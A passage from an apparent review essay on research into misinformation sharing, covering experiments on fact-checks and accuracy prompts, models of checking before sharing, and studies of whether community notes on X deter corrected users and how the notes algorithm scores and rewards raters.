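Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev (2022), in *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts*, tested fact-checks and extra clicks on Facebook during the 2019 European election campaign. They showed French adults false statements by a far-right populist party, gave one group a fact-check, and let another group choose whether to read one. Both versions cut sharing by about 45 per cent, and each additional click needed to share a statement also cut it substantially. Because all the statements were false, the experiment could not show whether the same measures would also reduce sharing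 of true ones. It also could not show whether people stopped because they changed their minds about the statement, worried about how sharing it would look, or lost patience.

### Five groups and four tweets

Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023), in *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth*, tried to separate these explanations with 3,501 US Twitter users during the 2022 midterm campaign. *Econometrica* published the article in September 2026, according to IDEAS/RePEc's *Emeric Henry*. In the 2023 working paper, each participant saw two true and two false political tweets. One of the false ones said that the Supreme Court had just voted to ban condoms, and one of the true ones said that Americans could now apply for student debt relief. Participants could then share one of the four tweets or none. The groups differed in what happened before that choice:

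- **No policy:** participants went straight to the choice.
- **Extra click:** participants learned that they would have to confirm their choice on another screen.
- **Priming:** a screen asked participants to think carefully and reminded them that a lot of false news circulates on social media.
- **Offered fact-check:** a screen offered checks of the two false tweets by PolitiFact, an independent fact-checker. Participants could open one, both or neither.
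- **Assessment:** participants rated the accuracy and political slant of all four tweets first. The other groups did this after choosing.

| | Shared a false tweet | Shared a true tweet | False share of all tweets shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No policy** | 28.0% | 29.7% | 49% |
| **Extra click** | −3.6 points | +0.5 points | 45% |
| **Priming** | −11.5 points | +8.1 points | 30% |
| **Offered fact-check** | −13.6 points | −7.8 points | 40% |
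| **Assessment** | −14.1 points | −1.7 points | 33% |

The extra click and the assessment had no statistically detectable effect on the sharing of true tweets. Offering a fact-check roughly halved the sharing of false tweets, much as in France, but it also cut the sharing of true tweets by a quarter. Priming was the only treatment that increased the sharing of true tweets.

That increase may not carry over to a real feed, because participants could share only one tweet. Someone who gave up a false tweet but still wanted to post something had to pick another from the same short list. On a real feed, people can share as many posts as they like, so giving up one does not make room for another. The study also measured sharing by what participants chose inside the survey. In the no-policy group, 57.7 per cent chose a tweet to share, but only 11.3 per cent went on to complete the retweet on Twitter.

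### Motives for sharing

In the model behind the experiment, a user decides whether to share a political story with followers. Nobody knows for certain whether Democratic or Republican policies are right, but the user leans one way. A small fraction *q* of people are "informed", meaning they can tell whether any story is true. Followers use the shared story to update their beliefs about politics and about the user, then choose a political action, such as how to vote.

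The user has three motives. Persuasion brings followers' actions closer to the user's own politics. Partisan signalling shows followers which side the user is on. Reputation is the benefit of seeming informed. Guriev and colleagues prove that in equilibrium the value of sharing a story is

*V* = α₀ + α₁ν + α₂*a* + α₃ν*a*,

where ν is the probability the user gives to the story being true, *a* measures how well it fits the user's politics, and α₀ is its general appeal.

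Reputation makes α₁ positive, because informed followers who receive a false story will suspect that the user is uninformed. The two partisan motives, persuasion and signalling, both make α₂ positive but have opposite effects on α₃. Persuasion makes α₃ positive, because informed followers ignore false stories and a partisan story therefore persuades more people if it is true. Signalling makes α₃ negative, because sharing a false story somewhat harms the user's reputation, and mainly a committed partisan would accept that harm to show loyalty. The estimate of α₃ was positive in every group, though not significantly in the assessment group, so persuasion seems to have mattered more than signalling.

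The estimate of α₁ is weaker evidence for the reputation motive. Someone who disliked spreading falsehoods but didn't think about followers would also prefer stories that seemed true. The experiment didn't vary who would see the tweet, so it cannot distinguish a dislike of spreading falsehoods from concern about reputation.

### Separating belief, reputation and friction

In this model, an interruption can affect sharing through three channels. It can change what people believe about a tweet, make reputation more salient (so that accuracy counts for more in deciding whether to share), or add friction by making sharing take more effort. Guriev and colleagues estimated each channel from a different part of the data.

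Participants rated the accuracy of tweets, as a measure of their beliefs, and earned a bonus for good guesses. The average rating of false tweets was 38.9 per cent in the no-policy group, 5.3 points lower with priming and 6.2 points lower when participants were offered a fact-check.

To measure salience, they looked only at people who shared something and estimated how strongly the accuracy ratings predicted which tweet those people picked. This coefficient, α₁, was 1.04 with no policy, 2.14 with priming and 2.00 with the offered fact-check. If two politically neutral, equally appealing tweets were rated 80 and 40 per cent likely to be true, the odds of picking the more credible one would be exp(0.4α₁) to 1, so 60 per cent of people would pick it with no policy and 70 per cent with priming.

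To measure friction, the study looked at the probability that people shared anything at all, controlling for how attractive they found the available tweets. Offering a fact-check lowered this probability by 19.8 percentage points, and the assessment lowered it by 14.7 points. The extra click and priming each lowered it by 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

The researchers then simulated sharing with some channels switched on and others off. A channel's effect depends on which others are already on, so they averaged it over every order of switching the channels on, a method called Shapley decomposition. The table gives the results in percentage points, unadjusted for participants' backgrounds.

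| | Belief (false / true tweets) | Reputation (false / true tweets) | Friction (false / true tweets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extra click** | 0.0 / −0.4 | −0.9 / +4.1 | −2.9 / −3.7 |
| **Priming** | −1.2 / +0.7 | −7.6 / +11.3 | −2.7 / −4.4 |
| **Offered fact-check** | −1.2 / +0.6 | −1.8 / +6.0 | −10.5 / −14.6 |
| **Assessment** | −0.7 / +0.1 | −5.6 / +7.9 | −7.5 / −10.6 |

Changed beliefs explain little of the effect, even when people could read a professional fact-check, partly because beliefs barely moved. Only 42 per cent of the fact-check group opened the check on one false tweet, and 55 per cent opened the check on the other. Beliefs also had little influence on choices to begin with. At the no-policy value of α₁, a fall of 6.2 points in perceived accuracy lowers the odds of picking a neutral tweet over a given alternative by about 6 per cent. Even a fall from 38.9 per cent to zero would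 lower those odds by only a third.

In this experiment, the offer of a fact-check reduced the sharing of false tweets mainly through friction, which discouraged people from sharing anything. In the working paper's decomposition, friction accounts for 10.5 of the 13.4 points and reputation for only 1.8. These figures for false tweets don't support the paper's conclusion that fact-checking works mostly by making reputation salient.

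Guriev and colleagues also suggest that cheap, error-prone algorithmic flags could replace much professional fact-checking, since the content of the check hardly matters. The evidence doesn't go that far. Flags may make people worry about their reputation only because people expect flags to be right, and they could stop expecting this after seeing errors.

### Doubts about the estimates

In *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth (Guriev, Henry, Marquis, and Zhuravskaya) Comments*, a set of slides responding to the paper, Lemoli praises the experiment but notes that the sample was more educated and Democratic than Twitter's users. He also finds some of the mechanisms puzzling. For example, the priming screen made people more sceptical of the false tweets, but rating the tweets didn't. He suggests that priming may have led some people to share a true tweet instead of a false one, which would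 fit the concern about the single choice.

Lemoli also asks what people inferred about the two tweets without fact-checks. Guriev and colleagues report no implied truth effect, because the offer of fact-checks left ratings of the true tweets almost unchanged. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −2.5 to +1.5 points, so the result is compatible with an effect the size of the one in Pennycook's first experiment, where ratings of true headlines rose by only 1.2 points.

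The salience channel is also the least directly measured of the three. The researchers did not ask participants how much they were thinking about their reputation, but inferred it from the stronger link between accuracy ratings and choices, which could have other causes. People who had just read a fact-check or thought hard about the tweets might have made fewer careless choices. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because less carelessness would strengthen the influence of both accuracy and politics, whereas the estimates show the influence of accuracy growing relative to that of persuasion.

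### Followers who do not know about the warning

Only the participants saw the warnings. Their followers did not know about the experiment, so Guriev and colleagues treat what followers infer from a shared tweet as unchanged. If a platform warned everyone, followers would know that anyone who shared a false story had done so after a warning. This could make the story more embarrassing to share, which would make the warnings more effective. It could also make sharing the story a better signal of loyalty, which would encourage committed partisans to share it.

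Their simulation of digital literacy training gives a rough estimate of how much followers' reactions could matter. Training raises *q*, the informed share of users and followers, from 4 to 6 per cent. In the new equilibrium, false sharing falls by 6.6 points and true sharing rises by 13.1. About 5.5 points of the fall in false sharing come from users expecting their followers to be better informed, and the rest from users' own knowledge.

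These effects look too large for training that reaches one person in fifty. Their size is partly due to how the researchers measured *q*. In the model, the influence of accuracy, α₁, equals *q* times the weight on reputation times a term for how followers judge the user, so raising *q* from 4 to 6 per cent directly increases α₁ by half. The 4 per cent includes only people who rated all four tweets correctly with complete certainty, a standard that Lemoli thinks may be too strict. If a fifth of users were informed enough to embarrass someone, another two percentage points would increase *q* by only a tenth.

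Guriev and colleagues acknowledge that repeated warnings may also lose their effect as people get used to them. Lemoli points out that the producers of false news could react, as the outlets in the publishing game do.

### Accuracy prompts and the hope of being liked

The priming screen is one kind of "accuracy prompt", which reminds people about accuracy without telling them which posts are false. *Collaboration finds accuracy 'nudges' decrease misinformation-sharing on both sides* (Fleischman, 2024) describes a joint analysis of 21 surveys, covering more than 27,000 people, by two research teams with opposing views. The teams found that prompts improved what both liberals and conservatives shared.

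The gains are not always large. *Battling the coronavirus 'infodemic' among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria* found that prompts cut misinformation sharing by 2.3 percentage points, while warning flags had no effect. Wording may also matter, since a more explicit appeal to people's ability to help solve the problem reduced sharing of both true and false content in *Shoves, nudges and combating misinformation*. In an experiment with 10,000 X users during the 2024 US campaign, *Fighting misinformation with truth* found that interventions worked much better when people also saw uncontroversial true news, which they could easily tell apart from falsehoods.

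Psychologists usually explain prompts as a matter of attention. In a well-known 2021 study led by Pennycook, people rated the accuracy of one headline and then said which others they would share. The explanation was that people care about accuracy, but social media distracts them with thoughts of pleasing their followers, and the prompt redirects their attention. Genot (2023), in *A "Game of Like"*, objects that this treats sharing as a private choice, even though the reward depends on how others react. He proposes a utility function of the form

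*U* = γ × (personal value of the content) + (1 − γ) × (value of others' reactions),

where γ is the weight a user puts on personal taste. If γ = 1, other people's reactions are irrelevant. If γ = 0 for everyone, people post whatever they expect others to reward. Genot's example is pictures of cats in precarious positions, which could fill a network even if nobody there particularly liked them.

Genot objects that a prompt might work through the desire for approval instead of competing with it. Suppose a user cares only about likes, and expects 10 for a funny false post and 8 for a true one. After a prompt reminds them that followers value accuracy, the user now expects 5 and 9. They share the true post, but don't care any more about the truth.

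The two explanations have different implications for a prompt shown to everyone. If users are looking for approval, the prompt's effect depends on whether followers reward accuracy. Followers who had seen the same prompt might reward accuracy more, which would reinforce the effect. But if they kept liking the funny false posts, users would learn to ignore the prompt. An experiment that prompts one user and measures only the decision to share cannot show which would happen.

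Genot's model is a sketch without estimates, and it doesn't show that approval explains the existing results. He suggests using methods developed for guessing games to test whether different kinds of prompt change how people reason about other users. A simpler test would randomise whether followers can see or react to a shared post. If the prompt works through approval or reputation, it should have less effect when nobody can respond.

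### Paying to check

In the models so far, users only decide whether to share. They can also check whether a story is true, but this takes time even when someone else has already written a fact-check. Cisternas and Vásquez (2022), in *Misinformation in Social Media*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper revised in 2024, centre their model on the decision whether to check. Suppose a fraction ψ of the stories in circulation are false. A user gains *b* from sharing a true story, loses ℓ from sharing a false one, and loses *t* by checking.

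| Choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | 0 |
| **Share without checking** | (1 − ψ)*b* − ψℓ |
| **Check, and share only if true** | (1 − ψ)*b* − *t* |

Comparing the payoffs shows that a user checks only if two conditions hold. Checking is better than sharing without checking if ψℓ > *t*, that is, if the expected loss from sharing a false story exceeds the loss from checking. Checking is better than staying silent if (1 − ψ)*b* > *t*, that is, if the expected benefit from sharing a true story exceeds the loss from checking.

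When other users check more, they pass on fewer false stories, so ψ falls. This lowers ψℓ, which gives people who would otherwise share without checking less reason to check, so checking is a strategic substitute for them. The fall in ψ also raises (1 − ψ)*b*, which gives people who would otherwise stay silent more reason to check, so checking is a strategic complement for them.

The substitute effect is central to Papanastasiou's 2020 sequential model, in which a story passes from one user to the next. Suppose a new story has a 40 per cent chance of being false, and half of users check what they receive and stop it if it is false. Of 100 such stories, 60 true and 20 false ones reach a second user, so each story that user sees has a 25 per cent chance of being false. With ℓ = 10 and *t* = 3, the second user would have checked a new story, because 0.4 × 10 = 4 is more than 3, but won't check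 a shared one, because 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 is less than 3. If later users reason in the same way, a false story that gets past the first user can reach many others unchecked. The platform in the model has to decide whether to pay for its own check.

### Making checks cheaper

Cisternas and Vásquez's model allows for both effects, and for producers who make more false stories when more people share without checking. Each story reaches one user and, if that user shares it, one more. A small example shows how several equilibria can arise. Production is fixed at 55 false stories in every 100, with *b* = 1 and *t* = 0.5. Of 100 users, 25 hardly mind sharing a falsehood (ℓ = 0.1), 10 mind somewhat (ℓ = 0.9) and 65 mind a lot (ℓ = 4).

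| | Nobody checks | 65 users check |
|---|---|---|
| **Users who share without checking** | 25 | 35 |
| **Views of true stories** | 56 | 90 |
| **Views of false stories** | 69 | 74 |
| **Share of views that are false** | 55% | 45% |

If nobody checks, a check is worth 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05, so nobody has a reason to start. If the 65 most careful users check, true stories circulate more widely and a check is worth about 0.55 − 0.5 = 0.05, so those users have a reason to continue. The 10 users in the middle, who stay silent when nobody checks, share without checking when the feed is cleaner. False stories therefore get more views even though most users check, but users are still better off. Cisternas and Vásquez prove that when several equilibria exist, the one with the most false news production is the best for users.

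If the platform cuts the cost of a check to 0.44, checking becomes worthwhile even when nobody else does it, and the first equilibrium disappears. Views of false stories rise from 69 to 74. At a cost of 0.35, the 10 users in the middle also check, and these views fall back to 69. They would fall further only if the cost were close to zero, because the remaining 25 users have little to lose.

A small experiment would not detect the rise, because the users in the middle stop checking only after everyone else's checks have made false stories rarer in the feed. If the platform offered the easier check, at 0.44, to a few users while nobody else was checking, the careful users and those in the middle would all start checking and would share only true stories.

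At the original cost of 0.5 there is also a third equilibrium, in which 30 of the 65 careful users check and the others stay silent. In this equilibrium, lowering the cost to 0.48 reduces the number who check to 17 and raises the false share of views from 50 to 52 per cent, because the careful users must remain indifferent between checking and silence. Cisternas and Vásquez find the same perverse effect in their full model. It may have little practical importance, though, since a few extra checkers would make checking worthwhile for all the rest and move the platform to the equilibrium where 65 check.

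Making checks easier can also leave the spread of false news unchanged. Cisternas and Vásquez (2023) show in an earlier draft of *Misinformation in Social Media* that this happens if only people who previously shared nothing start checking. They expect this pattern across age groups, with cautious younger users starting to check while older users keep sharing without checking. Among people of the same age, they expect popular users to share more but also to have more reputation to lose, so easier checks could lead people who do spread false news to start checking. They cite the French experiment in support, because the people most inclined to share were also more inclined to check.

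### Which way other users would respond

The models differ on how one user's caution affects others. In the sharing game, sharing is a complement, meaning that users have more reason to share when others do. Caution therefore spreads, and a warning would have a larger effect across a whole platform than in a test on a few users. When checking is a substitute, other users check less as misinformation in the feed falls, so the platform-wide effect would be smaller than in the test.

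The implied truth effect in Pennycook's experiments gives some support to the second possibility. On a real platform, though, users rarely know whether a friend checked a story before sharing it.

A better test would vary the proportion of users in a community who get warnings or one-click fact-checks, and track the users who get neither. If sharing is a complement, untreated users should share fewer false stories in communities where most people are treated. If checking is a substitute, untreated users in those communities should open fewer fact-checks and share more false stories. Researchers would also need to know what each person did before the experiment, because the complementary effect of checking should appear among people who had mostly stayed silent. The experiment would have to run long enough for users to notice that their feeds had changed.

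## Do corrections deter the people who are corrected?

Unlike warnings, which people see before they share a post, corrections arrive after many readers have already seen it. A correction could still prevent the next false post if it makes the sender more careful. Two large field studies had different results. Facebook users shared less misinformation after professional fact-checkers debunked a story they had posted, but X users changed their behavior little after other users added a public note to their posts.

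### When a correction should deter

Suppose a sender gains *g* by posting a false story instead of whatever they would otherwise have posted. The chance of a correction is *p*, and a correction costs the sender *k*. A sender who weighs these up will stop posting false stories if

*pk* > *g*.

In the inspection game at the start, *g* was 1 and *k* was 5 (the lost gain of 1 plus the penalty of 4), so the break-even review rate was 1/5.

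The chance *p* depends on how likely a story is to be checked and how likely the check is to succeed. If fact-checkers examine half of all false stories and can settle 60 per cent of those, *p* is 0.3. *Communication with Strategic Fact-Checking* (Levkun, 2022) models a fact-checker whose checks cost money and sometimes fail. The fact-checker's best policy is to check every claim if the cost is below a threshold and none if it is above, so a small rise in costs could remove the deterrent.

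Even an effective threat of correction may not change the later behaviour of people who are corrected. If senders already know the chance of correction, *p*, and the penalty, *k*, those whose expected penalty *pk* exceeds their gain *g* have stopped, and the rest have accepted the risk. A correction should change what the rest do next only if it changes their estimate of *p* or *k*, or if the next correction will bring a heavier penalty. If a sender estimates the chance of correction at 10 per cent from ten earlier posts, one more correction raises the estimate to 2 in 11, or 18 per cent. If the estimate is based on a hundred earlier posts, it rises only to 11 in 101, or 10.9 per cent.

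Criminologists distinguish specific deterrence, the effect of a punishment on the person punished, from general deterrence, the effect of the threat of punishment on everyone. A study that compares corrected users with uncorrected ones on the same platform measures only specific deterrence, because both groups face the same threat of correction.

### What a note costs the post

One part of *k* is the audience a post loses when a correction appears. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, measured this loss on X between March and June 2023. They tracked 40,078 posts for which users had proposed corrections, called community notes. X displayed notes on 6,757 of these posts. For each post with a displayed note, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts without displayed notes whose engagement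 had followed the same path until the note appeared.

Over the next 48 hours, notes cut new reposts by 46.1 per cent. But most reposting had already happened, so total reposts fell by only 11.6 per cent and total views by 5.5 per cent. The loss depended heavily on speed:

| Time from post to note | Change in reposts after the note | Change in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| **1–12 hours** | −49.6% | −24.9% |
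| **12–23 hours** | −44.1% | −12.3% |
| **23–47 hours** | −38.8% | −4.3% |
| **Over 47 hours** | −6.2% | −0.1% |

Posts that attract quick notes may differ in other ways, so speed may not explain the whole pattern. In the slowest group, notes seem to have revived interest in old posts, with new views rising by 13.6 per cent and new replies by 27.0 per cent.

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, found a similar gradient using difference-in-differences. Notes that appeared 4 to 8 hours after a post cut later reposts by 68.0 per cent, and those that appeared after 20 to 24 hours cut them by 46.1 per cent. Their average reduction of 62.0 per cent is higher than Slaughter's, partly because it includes 2024, when notes had more effect. For the months both studies cover, their estimates are between 46 and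 55 per cent. The median note took 18.1 hours to appear, while the average post received half of its first 36 hours' reposts in about 6 hours. That delay may also explain why another analysis by some of the same researchers, cited in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), found no effect of notes on engagement with misinformation.

These figures give a rough idea of how much the loss of reach can deter senders. Suppose a false story would get 120 reposts and the sender's true alternative would get 100, so *g* is 20 reposts. The average note removes 11.6 per cent of the 120, or about 14 reposts, so the sender still does better with the false story even if a note is certain. A note in the first 12 hours removes about 30 reposts, but such notes would have to appear on at least two-thirds of false posts to make the sender stop.

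If a correction also cuts the reach of the sender's next 20 posts by a tenth, and each would have had 100 reposts, the sender loses another 200 reposts and *k* rises from 14 to 214. A correction rate just above 9 per cent is then enough to deter the sender. Reducing the reach of an account's later posts can therefore deter at lower correction rates than the loss of one post's audience alone.

Community notes seem to have few such lasting consequences. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* cites a 2023 study in which users gained followers, likes and engagement after their posts received notes, so *k* might be negative for some of them. Later research found no meaningful change in followers.

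### What people posted afterwards

*Fact-Checking and Misinformation* (Cagé, Gallo and colleagues, December 2025) studies Facebook with the help of Agence France-Presse (AFP), the French news agency, whose fact-checkers work with Meta. One of the researchers, Emeric Henry, also worked on the sharing experiments in the last section. For 18 months from December 2021, the team recorded the stories that fact-checkers proposed at AFP's daily editorial meetings, and compared those AFP checked with similar ones it did not.

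Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, reports that one of the researchers worked as a fact-checker at AFP throughout, and that the records cover 944 false narratives. AFP left some of these unchecked because it ran out of time, and these make a good control group. It left others unchecked because it couldn't find definitive evidence, and stories that are hard to disprove may spread differently even without a fact-check.

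Fact-checking reduced the circulation of misinformation by about 8 per cent, and the whole effect came from stories that AFP rated "False". The deletion of posts more than doubled. People whose posts appeared in fact-checked stories also became less likely to share misinformation. Only this last result bears directly on deterrence. The 8 per cent includes any effect of Meta's own actions. At the time, Meta put prominent labels on posts rated false and reduced their distribution by an undisclosed method.

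Chuai, Renault and colleagues looked for the same change on X in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026, first posted in August). Their data cover 19,854 accounts and nearly 12 million original posts. They matched 29,049 posts that had received public notes between October 2022 and June 2024 with 28,886 control posts whose proposed notes X never displayed. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The researchers assigned each control post a "pseudo-correction" at the age its matched post had reached when its note appeared. They then compared how the accounts' posting changed, focusing on each account's first correction.

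To identify misleading posts, the researchers used a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, to score each post. Because of the cost, they scored the full sample's posts only for the four days before and after a correction. They extended the window to four weeks for the quarter of accounts with the most misleading posts before the correction.

| | Period before and after | Change | 95% confidence interval |
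|---|---|---|---|
| **All accounts: original posts** | 4 weeks | −0.1% | −2.7% to +2.6% |
| **All accounts: misleading posts** | 4 days | +3.8% | −0.7% to +8.4% |
| **All accounts: misleading share of posts** | 4 days | −0.6 points | −1.7 to +0.5 points |
| **Most misleading quarter: original posts** | 4 weeks | +10.2% | +3.6% to +17.2% |
| **Most misleading quarter: misleading posts** | 4 weeks | +8.3% | +0.9% to +16.2% |

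The last result is not statistically significant once adjusted for the number of comparisons, and Chuai and colleagues call it suggestive. The evidence that the same accounts post more overall is stronger. Neither result suggests that corrections restrain these accounts, which are the ones a platform would most like to deter.

Deletions can rise without any deterrence. Chuai and colleagues' earlier study found that X users deleted 17.3 per cent of their posts with displayed notes and 9.8 per cent of those without them. By the time someone decides whether to delete a corrected post, it has already received most of its reposts. If leaving it up would bring 5 more reposts and embarrassment as bad as losing 8, the user deletes it. Before the next false post, a correction is only a possibility, so the same embarrassment counts for 8 times its probability *p*, or 0.16 at a 2 per cent correction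 rate.

Some deletions may be the platform's decision rather than the poster's. Cazzamatta (2026), in *From moderation to chaos*, examined 2,053 articles by Meta's fact-checking partners in eight countries and found that about 30 per cent of the false content had disappeared. It was unclear whether Facebook or the people who posted the content had removed it.

### How large a fall the X study could have missed

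The interval for misleading posts extends only as far as a fall of 0.7 per cent, so the data are hard to reconcile with even a 1 per cent fall in the four days after a note. This is partly because the estimate happened to be positive. Judging by the interval's width alone, a study this precise would detect a true fall of 6 per cent about 80 per cent of the time, and a fall of 4 per cent about half the time.

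Errors by the language model make the study less sensitive than this. In a test on claims that PolitiFact had already checked, the model flagged 92 per cent of the false or mostly false ones, but also 48 per cent of the true or mostly true ones. Suppose a user writes 100 posts, of which 20 are misleading. At these error rates, the model flags about 57. If a correction leads the user to replace 4 of the misleading posts with accurate ones, the number flagged drops to about 55. A 20 per cent fall in misleading posts would look like a 3 per cent fall in flagged posts, which the study would usually miss. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because PolitiFact picks disputed claims, and everyday posts should be easier to recognise as harmless.

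A larger gap is that the study did not measure misleading posts after the fourth day for most accounts. If people take a week or two to become more careful, the data would not show it, although their total posting over four weeks did not change.

### Why the two studies might disagree

Meta's penalties are the obvious explanation. Facebook reduced the distribution of posts rated "False", whereas a community note mainly adds a visible comment. In the AFP study, only "False" ratings reduced circulation, which fits this explanation. But "False" is also the clearest verdict, so readers may have paid more attention to it.

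An older case shows that reach penalties can fail to deter. Pieuvre.ca, a Canadian science news site, describes a study of Facebook accounts that had repeatedly shared false stories. Their reach dropped by 43 or 62 per cent, depending on the data. In Facebook groups, engagement per post halved from June 2020, but the groups doubled their posts between 2019 and that summer, which made up for the loss. A group that wants a fixed number of reactions needs twice as many posts if the platform halves its reach. The pandemic began in the same period and gave people more to post about, so the penalty may not fully explain the increase.

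It also seems unlikely that people respond to professionals and ignore their peers. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* cites surveys in which half of US adults, and 70 per cent of Republicans, thought fact-checkers were biased. If trust in the corrector mattered most, notes written by peers should have worked better. The University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* reports that people were 32 per cent more likely to delete their posts when the notes on them were public, and attributes this to correction by peers. But peers also wrote the non-public notes used for comparison, so the result is evidence for the effect of publicity and does not show whether peers do better than experts.

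The chance of another correction is a more promising explanation. In the X study, 13.8 per cent of accounts received a second note within four weeks of the first. If an account with this overall risk made 10 misleading posts in that time, each post would have about a 1.5 per cent chance of receiving a note. By the deterrence condition, the account's loss from a note would then have to be 68 times its gain from the post. An AFP check applies to a whole story and can affect the many people who may have posted it, whereas an X note in this period usually applied to a single post.

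Posts that repeat well-known falsehoods are more likely to carry a note, but the odds vary between platforms. Indicator looked at claims that AFP's US bureau had debunked since April 2025, after Meta ended professional fact-checking in the United States. Notes appeared on 3.0 per cent of the Instagram posts making these claims, compared with 20.5 per cent of those on X.

If users learned from experience that notes were likely, later corrections should have had a larger effect than the first. Chuai and colleagues found no significant change in posting after a second, third, fourth or fifth correction. For the sixth and later corrections, the estimated change was −3.5 per cent, with an interval from −8.3 to +1.7. Users who keep posting after six corrections presumably tolerate them, so this is a weak test of what a typical user would learn.

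The effect of a correction also depends on the kind of account. Corrected accounts on X had about 420,000 followers on average, a figure raised by a few very large accounts, and 59 per cent were verified. Some of them probably gain a lot from attention. Politicians have more to lose from a correction, and they respond differently. *Fact-checking works* (2024), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, which has an interest in the answer, describes a study of 55 Italian members of parliament in which those who were publicly corrected made fewer false claims afterwards. Chuai and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which reminding US state legislators of possible fact-checks discouraged inaccurate statements, which is general deterrence because the reminder worked as a threat.

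A simpler possibility is that the two studies counted different things. The Facebook result is about sharing misinformation, while the X study counted only original posts, not reposts or replies. People might become more careful about what they share without changing what they write. An earlier experiment on Twitter provides some evidence against this. After users were publicly corrected for sharing false political news, their original posts stayed the same, but their reposts became lower in quality, more partisan and more toxic.

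Low statistical power alone is a poor explanation for the X result. The X study could have missed a fall like Facebook's if that fall was small, but not if it was large and immediate. Penalties and wider coverage seem to be more likely explanations, though neither study varied them.

### Isolating the penalty

A platform could separate the effect of the penalty from that of the correction by randomly assigning people who have posted a debunked story to one of three groups. All three would get the same label on the post. The second group would also lose some reach on later posts without being told, and the third would lose the same amount and receive a message explaining why. Comparing the first two groups would show how people react to a smaller audience, including whether they post more to compensate. Comparing the second and third would show the effect of knowing about the penalty. Independent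 checkers who did not know which group each person was in would then judge the accuracy of a sample of everything these people posted or shared over several months.

Researchers outside the platform might be able to use a natural experiment. X generally displays a note once its helpfulness score reaches 0.40, so they could compare people whose posts had notes scoring just above that threshold with people whose posts had notes scoring just below it. This would isolate the effect of a visible note. If a platform reserved its account-wide penalty for notes above a higher threshold, such as 0.50, the same comparison at that threshold would isolate the penalty's effect, because posts on both sides would carry notes.

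Neither design measures general deterrence, because people who have never been corrected may also respond to the threat. To measure it, the platform would have to announce the penalty in some regions but not others, and vary how many false posts it corrects. The deterrence condition multiplies *p* by *k*, so the penalty's effect should depend on the correction rate. In the earlier example, with a gain of 20 reposts and a penalty that raises *k* to 214, the expected loss from a false post is about 6 reposts at Instagram's correction rate of 3.0 per cent and 44 at X's rate of 20.5 per cent. The penalty should therefore deter that sender only at the higher rate. The platform would also have to keep measuring the correction rate in each region, because note writers and fact-checkers might be more reluctant to issue corrections that carry a penalty.

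## Rewarding Community Notes contributors for agreement

Volunteers write the notes on X and rate one another's, and an algorithm uses the ratings to decide which notes the public sees. In September 2022 X, then called Twitter, began to reward volunteers whose ratings matched the algorithm's eventual decision. The company wanted new contributors to show good judgement before they wrote notes. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that the rule also gave honest contributors a reason to rate notes the way they expected others to. The ratings would then be predictions of the algorithm's decision instead of independent opinions.

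### How ratings become a decision

A contributor can rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the algorithm, which Twitter's staff built when the programme still had that name. It predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

*r* = μ + *hᵤ* + *iₙ* + *fᵤgₙ*.

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, *hᵤ* is the user's leniency, and *iₙ* is the note's general helpfulness. The last term places the user and the note on a single scale of viewpoint, and it is positive when they are on the same side. The algorithm chooses the values that best fit all the ratings, without any information about anyone's politics. X displays a note if *iₙ* is at least 0.40.

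In a simple example with two notes, μ is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient (*h* = 0) and each has a viewpoint of either +1 or −1. Everyone on the plus side finds note A helpful and everyone on the minus side finds it unhelpful. The equation fits these ratings with *i* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.5. Note B gets helpful ratings from 80 per cent of each side, which gives *i* = 0.6 and *g* = 0. If nine of A's ten raters are on the plus side, 90 per cent of its ratings are helpful. Twitter's older rule, which required 84 per cent, would have displayed A and withheld B. The new rule displays B and withholds A, which is why researchers call it a bridging algorithm. In a Twitter survey, Republicans found the notes it chose more helpful than those chosen by simpler methods by about 10 percentage points, and Democrats did by about 3.

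The algorithm is also cautious about notes with few ratings. It penalises large values when it fits the equation, and it penalises *iₙ* five times as heavily as the viewpoint terms. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that this has the same effect as giving every note about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. A note with *k* ratings gets a score of

*iₙ* = (average rating after subtracting the other terms) × *k*/(*k* + 8.97).

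Note B's average is 0.6, so it would score only 0.32 after 10 ratings and would reach 0.40 with the 18th.

### Two rewards for agreement

After a first round of scoring, the algorithm drops the ratings of anyone whose ratings matched the outcome less than 66 per cent of the time, then scores the notes again. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* says that only ratings made before a note had a status count towards this figure, so nobody can improve their record by copying a known result. In the pilot data, this filter and a similar one for note writers removed about half of all raters. The filter seems to predate September 2022, because the documentation has separate rules for notes written before and after 18 May of that year.

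The September rule added a second reward, the right to write notes. Twitter announced that new contributors would start with a "Rating Impact" of zero and could write notes once it reached five. According to Social Media Today, the score rises when someone rates a note before it has a status and the rating matches the eventual result, and it falls when the rating doesn't match. If each match adds one point and each mismatch subtracts one, a contributor who matches 80 per cent of the time needs about 8 decided notes on average to reach five, while one who matches 60 per cent of the time needs 25. Writers can lose the right if at least three of their last five notes end up as "Not Helpful".

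### Mixing a judgement with a forecast

In the model, a contributor has a private judgement *r\**, which is the right-hand side of the rating equation plus a random error. The contributor also has a forecast *m* of the platform's verdict, and chooses a report *a* to maximise

−(ρ/2)(*a* − *r\**)² − ((1 − ρ)/2)(*a* − *m*)².

The first term is the discomfort of misreporting and the second is the expected cost of disagreeing with the outcome. The weight ρ lies between 0 and 1, and Alimohammadi and colleagues assume that it is lower for controversial notes. The best choice is a weighted average:

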